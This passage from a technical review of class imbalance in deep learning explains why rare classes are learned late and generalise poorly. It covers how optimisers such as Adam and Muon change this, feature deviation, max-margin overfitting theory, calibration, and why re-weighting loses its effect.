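The network learned the distinctions in the predicted order, but not with the predicted timing. It took 3.75 times as long to separate majority from minority classes as to separate the two majority classes, while the model predicts a ratio of 1.35. The experiment used cross-entropy and a different optimiser, so a close match would have been surprising. The timing also depended on the choice of digits. With re-weighting, the network learned 0 and 1 very early when they were the minority classes but took longer to learn 2 and 3, probably because 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart.

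The last column comes from a theorem about re-weighting. Suppose training multiplies the loss of each example by a weight proportional to one over the square root of its class's frequency. The three patterns then develop faster by factors of

$$\sqrt{\frac{R+1}{R}}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{R}+1}{\sqrt{R+1}}, \qquad \sqrt{R+1},$$

which for $R = 10$ are 1.05, 1.25 and 3.32. The weakest pattern gains the most and now appears at the same time as the strongest. The majority–minority distinction comes last, 13 per cent later. As $R$ grows, the gap between the first and last patterns never exceeds 41 per cent. Without re-weighting, the last pattern takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long as the first, or ten times as long at a ratio of 100.

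With re-weighting, the network in the MNIST experiment had improved evenly on all four digits by step 70. In the model, training with and without re-weighting ends with the same logits, so the only effect of re-weighting is on when the network learns each distinction.

The delay grows with the square root of the imbalance ratio in this model and in direct proportion to the ratio in Kunstner and colleagues' analysis. Neither formula should be used to predict how many epochs a real network will need.

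### How gradient descent amplifies an imbalance

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse the delay without assuming a particular network. They split the loss into a majority part $L_1$ and a minority part $L_0$, and compare the minima of the total loss with those of $L_1$ alone, which do not depend on the minority examples.

Suppose the gradient and curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes) of $L_0$ never exceed a small number $\tau$, and the curvature of $L_1$ near its minima is at least $\delta$. Under some further smoothness conditions, every minimum of the total loss lies within $4\tau/\delta$ of a minimum of $L_1$. A small gradient descent step on the total loss can worsen the fit to the majority only within $2\tau/\delta$ of a point where the gradient of $L_1$ is zero. Everywhere else, the step improves that fit, whether or not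 it helps the minority.

A network can therefore get very close to its final parameters while still ignoring the minority, and covering the remaining distance can take a long time because the gradients there are tiny. Bachoc and colleagues measured this with ResNet-18, an image network, on a two-class dataset made from CIFAR images, with about 3 per cent of examples in the minority group. They first trained on the majority alone, then continued with all the data. The second stage changed the parameters by 0.6 per cent of their overall size but took an average of 469 epochs.

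They also tried ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 images, after removing images from one class. The next table gives the extra training needed to reach 90 per cent training accuracy on the reduced class, as a percentage of the time needed to reach 90 per cent overall. Each figure is a mean over three runs.

| Network (parameters) | 50 images left | 500 left | 1,500 left | 4,000 left |
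|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (0.5 million) | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 (11 million) | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 (42 million) | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

With 50 images left in the reduced class, ResNet-18's accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. It took almost four times as long to reach 90 per cent as accuracy on the whole dataset did, a delay of 292 per cent. Larger networks had shorter but still substantial relative delays. The relative delay also depends on the accuracy threshold. At 99 per cent accuracy, ResNet-18's delay with 50 images falls to 61 per cent, because accuracy on the whole dataset takes longer to reach that level.

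Rare groups were also learned later on census data, where high-income women made up 3 per cent of the training set. A network took 416 per cent longer to reach 90 per cent accuracy on this group than to reach it overall. Stopping training when overall accuracy looks good may therefore produce a network that treats the groups far more unequally than it would after more training.

### How much depends on the optimiser

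Most of the analysis so far concerns plain gradient descent, in which a parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its gradient's recent size. Without its running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every parameter by a fixed amount, up or down depending only on the sign of its gradient.

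In the one-parameter model, the sign of $\pi_k w_k$ does not depend on the prior, so sign descent moves all classes towards their solutions at the same speed. In the dataset of identical examples, sign descent lowers each class's loss exponentially, at the same rate for rare and common classes.

Kunstner and colleagues also explain why dividing by the gradient's size can help in less artificial cases. The best step size for a parameter is larger where the loss has less curvature. In the one-parameter model, the curvature for class $k$ is $\pi_k$, so the ideal step size is 10 for the common class and 10,000 for the rare one. A similar pattern appears in a linear classifier with many classes, once it gives the correct class a probability $p$ well above chance. If class $k$ is not too rare, the gradient for its weights is then roughly proportional to $(1-p)\pi_k$ and the curvature to $p(1-p)\pi_k$.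 Because both contain the prior $\pi_k$, the gradient's size can stand in for the curvature, and Adam takes relatively larger steps for rarer classes.

The difference is large in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and so treat each token as a class. Kunstner and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each with about a tenth of the data. Adam made progress on all ten groups, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version of gradient descent that uses small batches, made little or no progress on the rarest ones. Rare tokens together make up much of any text, so slow learning on them also kept the overall loss high.

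To check that class frequencies were responsible, they changed MNIST so that its class frequencies resembled those of text. They kept the ten digit classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by copying digits and adding a barcode in one corner. Half of the images belonged to these rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both halves. On the original MNIST, both optimisers reduced the loss to zero.

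Giving the whole gradient a fixed length helped less than switching to sign descent, so Adam's benefit comes mainly from changing the direction of the step. Increasing the weight of rare classes also improved SGD, which is what one would expect if imbalance is the cause.

Muon is a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices. It averages a matrix's gradient over recent steps, takes the singular value decomposition of the result, and sets all the non-zero singular values to one. Common classes tend to produce the larger singular values and rare classes the smaller ones, so Muon's steps are more equal across classes.

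In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) compare gradient descent with a simplified Muon on a linear model with three classes, whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Gradient descent learns the pattern for the smallest class about half as fast as the pattern for the largest. The simplified Muon learns all three patterns at the same speed until each reaches its final value, and both methods end at the same solution.

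They also trained image networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the majority classes were 20 times as large as the minority classes. Training with Muon gave higher test accuracy on the minority classes than training with momentum versions of normalised gradient descent and sign descent, especially early in training. Accuracy on the majority classes was similar for all three.

*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracies in this table for CIFAR-10 with a reduced car class. They are in per cent, averaged over the first 30 iterations. AdamW is a common variant of Adam.

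| Optimiser | Car class | Other classes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.0 | 92.9 | 6.9 |
| AdamW | 91.8 | 95.5 | 3.6 |
| Muon | 96.5 | 98.4 | 1.9 |

Part of Muon's lead comes from learning faster overall, since it does better on the other classes too, but it also has the smallest gap between the groups. This agrees with the theory of Lezane and colleagues, who derive upper bounds on how long training can remain in the initial phase, when every step favours the majority. If the minority's influence on the loss becomes ten times weaker, the bound grows a hundredfold for gradient descent but only tenfold for sign descent and simplified Muon. Because these are upper bounds, they cannot prove that one optimiser will be faster on a particular problem.

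Language models show a similar pattern with rare facts. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model became nearly perfect on the most frequent people whether it was trained with SGD, Adam or Muon. On the rarest people, it did poorly with SGD and better with Adam, and it learned faster and more evenly with Muon than with Adam.

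Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer model that stores $K$ facts. Suppose a fifth of the facts account for four fifths of the data. Training takes a single step, large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability close to one. After gradient descent, the worst-learned fact has a probability of order $K^{-15/16}$ at most, hardly better than the $1/K$ of a random guess. After Muon, its probability is almost as high as that of the best-learned fact. With sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, the result depends on how the model represents the facts. The model can learn them as evenly as with Muon, but for some representations the worst-learned fact has a probability of order $K^{-0.3}$ at most.

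In a separate test on ordinary web text, Wang and colleagues used Muon for some parts of a model and Adam for the rest. After 10,000 steps, the loss on new text was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the weights that earlier research had linked to stored facts achieved about 94 per cent of this reduction, with a loss of 3.59. Using it only for the weights that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to only reduced the loss to 3.89.

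Vasudeva and colleagues found Adam only slightly worse than Muon in most of their comparisons, and better on MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Neither optimiser removes the delay in learning rare classes. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a model on MNIST with Adam, it still learned the minority digits last. In preliminary tests with AdamW, Bachoc and colleagues found relative delays comparable to those with gradient descent. When Lezane and colleagues trained a small GPT-2, the loss on the rarest 5 per cent of tokens rose before falling with AdamW and Muon, and rose throughout the experiment with SGD.

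### Where late learning stops being an explanation

Delayed learning can explain why a network misclassifies rare examples it has already trained on, and it probably accounts for a good part of the failure on ImageNet-LT. If the tail classes used by Zhu, Raman and colleagues are roughly the few-shot classes, the accuracies they report imply that their plainly trained network still misclassified more than four fifths of its tail training images.

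Late learning matters even more for large language models, which often see each piece of text only once. Their performance on new text then stays close to their performance on training text, so a model that is slow to learn a token in training also predicts it badly in use. Kunstner and colleagues saw similar differences between frequency groups on new text in their GPT-2 experiment.

But once a network has fitted every training example, unfinished learning cannot explain its errors on new ones. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 30 two-class tabular datasets, using Adam for at least 250 epochs. Accuracy on the majority class reached 99 per cent within three epochs. On most of the datasets, training accuracy on the minority class fell to zero before rising, and the networks eventually fitted both classes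 almost perfectly. Test accuracy was still generally lower on the minority class than on the majority class, with larger gaps at higher imbalance ratios.

The exceptions show that class separation and the absolute number of examples matter as well as the imbalance ratio. One dataset had a ratio of 110 but very well-separated classes, and the network learned both classes at the same rate and did well on both at test time. A dataset with only seven minority examples had the early drop, while a much larger one with a higher ratio and similar overlap between classes did not.

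The order of learning might still affect which solution a network ends up with. Francazi and colleagues cite an earlier argument that the initial drop itself leads to overfitting, and their normalised method also did better on test data. But correcting the imbalance during training does not guarantee good results on new examples. Mustapha and colleagues repeated minority examples to balance the classes, which generally raised test accuracy on the minority but mostly lowered it on the majority. On the most imbalanced datasets, minority accuracy remained far from good.

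## Why do rare classes fail at test time even when every training example is fitted?

On small datasets, ordinary training often lasts long enough for a network to fit its rare classes almost as well as its common ones. Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data*, trained ResNet-32 for 200 epochs on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in the largest class and 50 in the smallest. They compared cross-entropy with focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly, and LDAM, which encourages larger margins on rarer classes. They also used cross-entropy on SVHN (photographs of house numbers, with the same 100-to-1 imbalance) and CelebA (faces, at 20 to 1). The table gives accuracies in per cent and generalisation gaps in percentage points.

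| Dataset and loss | Largest class: training | Test | Gap | Smallest class: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 98.2 | 94.1 | 4 | 96.0 | 62.3 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, focal loss | 99.5 | 96.0 | 3 | 98.0 | 39.3 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10, LDAM | 98.4 | 94.1 | 4 | 100.0 | 72.9 | 27 |
| SVHN, cross-entropy | 99.8 | 98.1 | 2 | 100.0 | 61.5 | 39 |
| CelebA, cross-entropy | 99.9 | 99.1 | 1 | 94.4 | 76.2 | 18 |

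In the first row, the network correctly classified 48 of the 50 training images in the smallest class but misclassified 377 of its 1,000 test images. The same type of network generalised well to every class when Dablain and colleagues trained it on the full, balanced dataset, so the class is not unusually hard. Fitting the rare images more closely did not reliably help. For example, focal loss raised training accuracy on the smallest class by two points, but test accuracy fell by 23.

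### Training and test images get different features

*Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2020) attributes these gaps to over-fitting of rare classes, which older machine learning algorithms often under-fit. The convolutional networks in the study gave a rare class's training images different features from new images of the same class, a mismatch the paper calls feature deviation. The final layer learns its boundary from the training features, so the new images tend to get low scores for their own class.

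Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, measure the deviation as a distance between averages. They scale every feature vector to length one and compute, for each class $y$,

$$\text{dis}(y) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \big\|\, \bar z^{\,(r)}_{y,\text{train}} - \bar z_{y,\text{test}} \,\big\| ,$$

where $\bar z_{y,\text{test}}$ is the average over the test images and $\bar z^{\,(r)}_{y,\text{train}}$ is the average over a random sample of the training images. They draw $R = 1{,}000$ samples, each the size of the smallest class. An average of 50 images is noisier than an average of 5,000, and without this step the rare class would show a larger distance by chance alone. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, the distance was still larger for the smallest class than for the largest, and it grew as training went on.

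Hou, Chang and colleagues (2023) later found the same pattern across whole long-tailed datasets. In *Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning*, they report that the distance between a class's average training and test features is larger for classes with fewer training examples. The test features also shift towards similar common classes. In their example, the features of one test photograph of a Chesapeake Bay retriever, a rare class, shift towards those of golden retrievers, and the features of another shift towards those of flat-coated retrievers.

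In *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, Dablain, Krawczyk and colleagues (2022) compared ranges instead of averages. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest value of every feature among the training images, then measured how far the test images went outside that range. On four datasets, this excess generally grew as classes became rarer. This is weaker evidence, because 50 training images will usually span a narrower range than 1,000 even if the network treats them all alike. A second comparison, between misclassified and correctly classified test images, avoids most of that problem. The excess was two to almost four times as large for the misclassified images, even though there were fewer of them and a smaller group should, by chance, span a narrower range.

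In the ResNet-32 experiments, Dablain and colleagues found that predictions for rare classes depended on very few of the network's 64 features. For over 90 per cent of the training images in the four smallest classes, the two largest contributions to the correct logit were enough to beat the runner-up class. In misclassified test images, many of the rare classes' strongest features had only about half their average training value. This suggests that the network fails on rare classes because it relies on a few strong responses that many new images do not produce.

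Ye and colleagues attribute feature deviation to the delay in learning rare classes. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to an example's features is $(p - t)\,w$, where $w$ is the final layer's weight vector, $p$ is the predicted probability of the common class, and $t$ is 1 for a common example and 0 for a rare one. If the network has already fitted the common class and still misclassifies a rare image, $p - t$ is close to 1 for that image and close to 0 for most common ones. Training then pushes the features of the few rare images hard across the boundary, through changes that only have to work for those images.

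To make the deviation visible, Ye and colleagues trained a network with two features on four CIFAR-10 classes, two with 5,000 images each and two with 50 each. At epoch 20, the network assigned every rare training image to a common class. By the end of training, it separated the four classes almost perfectly, but most test images from the rare classes were close to the boundary or on the wrong side. The researchers then slowed the fitting of common classes by mixing the features of common images with those of other images. This reduced the deviation and raised test accuracy from 78.3 to 83.7 per cent. On the full long-tailed CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 71.1 to 78.5 per cent.

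These results suggest that the order of learning affects the solution a network reaches, though mixing features could also help in other ways. But late learning cannot be the only cause, because rare classes overfit more even in a linear classifier whose final solution does not depend on what it learned first.

### Where gradient descent goes after fitting everything

With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters, so one score is enough:

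$$s(z) = w \cdot z + w_0 .$$

The classifier predicts the rare class when $s$ is positive. Let $y$ be $+1$ for rare examples and $-1$ for common ones, so $y\,s$ is positive when the prediction is correct. Cross-entropy is then $\log(1 + e^{-y s})$.

A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of $w$ and $w_0$ classifies every training example correctly. The loss then has no minimum, because doubling $w$ and $w_0$ leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles every $y\,s$, which lowers the loss on every example. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss forever by making the weights larger, and only their direction converges.

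That direction depends on the examples nearest the boundary. Once the weights are large, the loss on an example is about $e^{-ys}$. If two examples have scores of 10 and 20 on the correct side, the first has about 22,000 times the loss of the second. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the nearest examples, so gradient descent turns the boundary away from them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to the max-margin solution, the boundary whose smallest distance to any training example is as large as possible.

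The weights converge to the max-margin direction very slowly, at a rate only logarithmic in the convergence of the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes how the weights steadily grow in length late in training while slowly rotating towards this direction. According to *Position* (2026), other researchers have extended the result to deep networks that are homogeneous, meaning that scaling all the parameters scales the output by a fixed power of the same factor. In small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, they found that the margin, measured relative to the size of the parameters, kept growing after the networks had fitted every training example.

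New examples of a rare class are more likely to fall on the wrong side of the max-margin boundary than new examples of a common class, even though the boundary is equally far from the nearest training example of each.

### How fitting distorts the rare class most

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, work out why in a model with two classes. A share $\pi$ of the examples is rare. Each example is a vector of $d$ features,

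$$z = y\,\mu + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is an independent normal variable with variance 1 in every dimension. The rare class is thus a round cloud centred on $\mu$ and the common class an identical cloud centred on $-\mu$. The classifier is the max-margin solution for $n$ training examples, with $w$ scaled to length one. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\mu$. A perfectly aligned classifier would have $\rho = 1$.

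For a new example, the noise has nothing to do with $w$. Its projection onto $w$ is an ordinary normal variable $G$ with mean 0 and variance 1, so

$$y\,s = \rho\|\mu\| + y\,w_0 + G .$$

Each class's scores on new examples follow a bell curve, centred on $\rho\|\mu\| + w_0$ for the rare class and $-\rho\|\mu\| + w_0$ for the common class. The test error for each class is the fraction of its curve that lies on the wrong side of zero.

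A training example is different because the classifier chose $w$ with that example's noise in view. Every training example must be at least the margin $\kappa$ from the boundary. Lyu and colleagues prove that, when $n$ and $d$ are large, the training scores follow

$$y\,s = \max\{\kappa,\ \rho\|\mu\| + y\,w_0 + G\} .$$

This is the same bell curve with every value below $\kappa$ moved up to $\kappa$. The training errors disappear because the classifier has tilted $w$ towards the noise in the examples that would otherwise have been too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

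There is a limit to how much it can do this. Call the distance by which an example's score has to move to reach $\kappa$ its push, which is zero for examples already beyond the margin. The theory requires

$$\pi\,\overline{\text{push}^2_{\text{rare}}} + (1-\pi)\,\overline{\text{push}^2_{\text{common}}} \;\le\; (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where the bars are averages within each class. Lyu and colleagues describe the right-hand side as an "overfitting budget" that both classes share. It grows with the number of dimensions per example, and also when $w$ turns away from $\mu$, which makes the classifier worse on new data.

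Because the left-hand side is an average over all examples, a long push costs little if few examples need it. The classifier chooses $w_0$ to get the largest margin from the budget, and the best choice satisfies

$$\pi\,\overline{\text{push}}_{\text{rare}} = (1-\pi)\,\overline{\text{push}}_{\text{common}} .$$

If the rare class makes up 15 per cent of the data, its average push is $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$ times as long as the common class's. The boundary moves towards the rare class, where long pushes add little to the total because there are few examples. This shift isn't visible in the training scores, since every rare training example ends up at or beyond the margin. New rare examples get no push, so their scores show where the boundary lies.

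### The simulation and three real datasets

Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples in 4,000 dimensions, with 15 per cent in the minority class and $\|\mu\| = 1.75$. The test scores followed two bell curves, and the training scores followed the same curves cut off at the margin. More than half of the minority's curve lay below the margin. For these values, the theory's equations give $\rho \approx 0.72$ and a margin of about 0.94, while the scores of new minority examples centre on 0.67. Fitting therefore has to raise the scores of about 61 per cent of the minority training examples to reach the margin, compared with 18 per cent of the majority.

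The same formulas show how much of the test error comes from each source. In the table, the true direction is the direction of $\mu$, and the midway boundary is the one that gives both classes equal error.

| Classifier | Minority misclassified | Majority misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin solution | 25% | 3% |
| Same direction, midway boundary | 10% | 10% |
| True direction, boundary for lowest ordinary error | 10% | 1% |
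| True direction, midway boundary | 4% | 4% |

Because the clouds overlap, even a perfect learner that minimises ordinary error would misclassify 10 per cent of the minority. The max-margin classifier misclassifies 25 per cent, and it makes more mistakes than that learner on the majority too. Its direction and the position of its boundary are both wrong, and the error in position harms only the minority.

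The truncation occurs when the number of dimensions $d$ is large relative to the number of examples $n$. Once $n/d$ passes a threshold, the data are no longer separable, and overfitting moves low training scores smoothly towards the correct side instead of stacking them at the margin. This distortion fades as $n/d$ grows further, until training and test scores have the same distribution.

Real features do not form perfectly round clouds, so Lyu and colleagues checked the prediction on three kinds of data. The first set had 953 blood cells of two T cell types, 20 per cent of them from the rarer type, described by the activity of 2,000 genes. The second had 555 CIFAR-10 images of dogs and deer, 10 per cent of them deer, described by 512 features from a ResNet-18. The third had 6,377 IMDb film reviews, 2 per cent of them negative, described by 768 features from the language model BERT. In all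 three, the training scores closely matched two truncated bell curves, and test accuracy was lower on the minority class.

The image and text experiments also separate this mechanism from feature deviation. Lyu and colleagues took examples from the original test sets, which the networks supplying the features had never trained on, and used half to train the final layer and half to test it. The training and test examples therefore had features from the same distribution. The minority class was still affected more, so the final layer can produce the effect by itself. In a network trained from start to finish, this effect would add to whatever the earlier layers do to fit the same rare examples.

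Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, reach a similar conclusion using a different approximation, which allows any number of classes, some easier to recognise than others. Training with cross-entropy until the loss is zero leads to the max-margin solution, which does badly on minority classes because noise from majority examples dominates the minority classes' weight vectors. They also tested nonlinear classifiers on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST (images of clothing). In their experiments with a kernel method, which draws curved boundaries, cross-entropy also generalised poorly.

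### Enough data, but the wrong boundary

A classifier could miss the rare class because its examples contain too little information, or because it puts the boundary in the wrong place. Lyu and colleagues find the conditions for each by letting the number of dimensions grow and tying everything else to it:

$$\pi \propto d^{-a}, \qquad \|\mu\|^2 \propto d^{\,b}, \qquad n \propto d^{\,1+c} .$$

A larger $a$ makes the minority rarer, a larger $b$ puts the classes further apart, and a larger $c$ gives more training examples per dimension. The number of minority examples per dimension is proportional to $d^{\,c-a}$, so $a - c$ measures how scarce they are.

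The classifier may also use an unequal margin, requiring the nearest minority example to be $\tau$ times as far from the boundary as the nearest majority example. Lyu and colleagues show that this changes only $w_0$, so the boundary moves away from the minority class without changing direction.

In their simulation, $d$ is 2,000, $b$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.1, and they vary $a$. As $d$ grows, the theorem predicts three outcomes:

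- For $a$ below 0.4, the standard classifier gets nearly all examples of both classes right.
- For $a$ between 0.4 and 0.7, the standard classifier gets nearly all minority examples wrong. With a suitably shifted boundary, it gets nearly all examples of both classes right.
- For $a$ above 0.7, no shift achieves a balanced accuracy better than chance.

The general thresholds are $a - c = b$ and $a - c = 2b$. A rough calculation shows where they come from. Suppose there are $r$ minority training examples, and take $w$ to be the difference between the two class averages instead of the exact max-margin direction. The majority's average is nearly exact. The minority's average is off by an error vector with a squared length of about $d/r$, made up of the noise in those $r$ examples. Before any rescaling, the typical scores are then

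$$\text{majority: } -2\|\mu\|^2, \qquad \text{new minority: } 2\|\mu\|^2, \qquad \text{minority in training: } 2\|\mu\|^2 + \frac{d}{r} .$$

The training examples score higher because $w$ includes their own noise. A boundary halfway between the two training groups lies at $d/2r$, and new minority examples fall on the wrong side once $d/r$ exceeds $4\|\mu\|^2$, but they remain well separated from the majority until $d/r$ becomes comparable to $\|\mu\|^4$. These are the two thresholds, up to constant factors.

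The simulation has about 4,280 training examples, and each class centre is 2.7 standard deviations from the midpoint. Someone who knew the true direction could classify 99.7 per cent of each class correctly, however rare the minority. Lyu and colleagues' equations for large $n$ and $d$ give these approximate error rates for the trained classifier:

| $a$ | Minority training examples | Minority missed, standard boundary | Each class misclassified, midway boundary |
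|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 437 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 45 | 93% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 10 | almost 100% | 18% |

The changes are gradual at 2,000 dimensions. Even with ten minority examples, a midway boundary would do better than chance, and that advantage disappears only in the limit of many dimensions.

In the middle row, the classifier fits all 45 minority examples with a margin of about 3.4, but new minority examples typically score about 1.5 on the wrong side of the boundary. Changing only $w_0$ reduces the share missed from 93 to 5 per cent. Because this shift adds no examples and leaves the learned direction unchanged, the 45 examples must have contained enough information to recognise the class, and the standard classifier did not use it. Estimating a reasonable shift does not require extra minority data either, because outside extreme cases the best $\tau$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{1/\pi}$, and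 the class prior is known from the training set.

With ten examples, scarcity causes much more of the error. The noise in those examples turns $w$ so far from $\mu$ that the two classes overlap heavily along $w$. Whether a class has enough examples depends on the number of dimensions and on how far apart the classes are. Forty-five examples could be far too few if the classes were closer together.

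### What the theory leaves out

This analysis covers a linear classifier with fixed features and two classes. Lyu and colleagues conjecture that similar truncation happens with more classes. They found it in a simulation with three classes and in CIFAR-10 features from classes of 500, 223 and 100 images, but they have no proof. The exponents $a$, $b$ and $c$ describe how a family of problems grows, so we can't use them directly to tell which regime a five-image class in CIFAR-100-LT belongs to.

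The two-class model's more serious restriction is that its features are fixed. In that model, shifting the boundary can always give both classes the same test error, and if the classifier has also fitted every training example, their generalisation gaps are then equal. On Places-LT, however, Zhu, Raman and colleagues found that the gap stayed at least 12 points wider for the tail at every strength of correction they tried. Their networks learned the features from the same skewed data, so feature deviation could account for some of the difference, as could a failure to ignore nuisance transformations in rare classes.

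The theory also describes the solution that training approaches in the limit of infinite time. Convergence to the max-margin direction is so slow that a real network may fit every example and still be some way from that solution. Lyu and colleagues computed the solution directly in their simulations.

### Unreliable probabilities

Overfitting affects a classifier's confidence as well as its decisions. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. When it gives examples a 70 per cent probability of belonging to a rare class, about 70 per cent of them should belong to one.

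Long training on separable data damages calibration in any class. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. If the weights double in length, the same example gets a score of 4 and a probability of 98 per cent, although the classifier has learned nothing new. Lyu and colleagues removed this effect by keeping $w$ at length one, but still found that imbalance made calibration worse. They simulated 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions and moved the boundary to where balanced accuracy was highest. As the minority became rarer, the classifier overstated the probabilities more. They saw the same trend in the IMDb reviews.

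Part of this miscalibration comes from moving the boundary. An example exactly on the midway boundary is equally likely under both classes, so its true probability of being rare is the rare class's prior. If that prior is 5 per cent, the classifier gives the example a 50 per cent probability of being rare when the true probability is 5 per cent. Retraining cannot avoid this while the same score must be both a balanced decision rule and a probability for the original mixture.

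Overfitting adds to the error. In numerical checks of the theory, Lyu and colleagues found that calibration error falls as the number of examples per dimension rises, at least when the minority class is under about a quarter of the data. They also proved that the mean squared error of the probabilities increases as the minority class gets rarer.

Poor calibration in turn weakens logit adjustment. Once a network has fitted every example, further training can keep enlarging the logits, but the adjustment depends only on the class priors and stays the same size, so it moves the boundary less and less.

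## Why does giving rare examples more weight often change little?

Growing logits also weaken re-weighting, the classic remedy for imbalance. If the weight for class $y$ is $1/(C\pi_y)$, the training loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\ell_i}{C\,\pi_{y_i}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_y L_y ,$$

so every class counts equally. For a classifier fixed in advance, this is an unbiased estimate of its balanced loss on new examples. Re-sampling achieves the same on average by showing rare examples more often.

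The weights matter when a model is too simple to fit all its training data. It has to make some errors, and the weights determine which errors add least to the loss. A large network can avoid this trade-off by fitting every example. Every $L_y$ then approaches zero, and so does any weighted average of them. The average also stops being an unbiased estimate of the loss on new examples, because the network has been fitted to the examples being averaged. If the loss on five memorised photographs is almost zero, multiplying it by 100 gives no information about the loss on a sixth.

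### An example with 101 points

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the score is $s = wx + w_0$, with positive scores for the rare class. There are 100 common examples at $x = -1$ and one rare example at $x = +1$, whose loss training multiplies by $W$. If $e^{-ys}$ stands in for cross-entropy, which it closely matches once the scores are large, the total loss is

$$W e^{-(w + w_0)} + 100\, e^{-(w - w_0)} .$$

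Gradient descent with very small steps, starting from $w = w_0 = 0$, gives

$$e^{\,w+w_0} = 1 + 2Wt, \qquad e^{\,w-w_0} = 1 + 200t,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The boundary is at $x = -w_0/w$:

| Training time $t$ | Boundary, $W = 1$ | Boundary, $W = 100$ | Boundary, $W = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.14 |
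| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.11 |

Without extra weight, the common examples push the boundary towards the rare one. A weight of 100 cancels this exactly, and a weight of 10,000 overcorrects. But all three boundaries approach 0, the max-margin solution, because $w$ keeps growing roughly as $\log t$ while $w_0$ settles at $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(W/100)$. The weight therefore adds only a fixed amount to a score that grows without limit. Its effect fades very slowly, though, and the boundaries in the outer columns are still 0.25 apart in the last row.

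The result does not depend on this arrangement of points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies do not move the max-margin boundary, which depends only on where the examples are. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the result for any fixed positive weights in a linear classifier. The classifier's distance from the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is training time, and the weights affect only how large that distance is at a given time. If no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights do shift the final boundary.

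### How the effect fades in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, provided the first experimental evidence. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and tried 17 weightings from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

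The differently weighted models also gave similar labels to individual images. Each model's label was a majority vote over nine runs, and on an average test image 82 per cent of the models gave the same label. Single runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78 per cent of the time. Voting raises the first figure somewhat, but the weights evidently mattered little by then.

The weights also had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 per cent of the training labels, which made some errors unavoidable on new data. They ran this test because cats and dogs may be so distinct that the ideal classifier is the same for any weights. In another test, they removed images from one class and weighted the loss to compensate, but the networks still favoured the larger class.

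The fading took far longer than ordinary training. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but when the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the predictions under the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. A network trained for less time can keep some of the early benefit that Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe. Model size also matters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weights affected larger models less than smaller ones.

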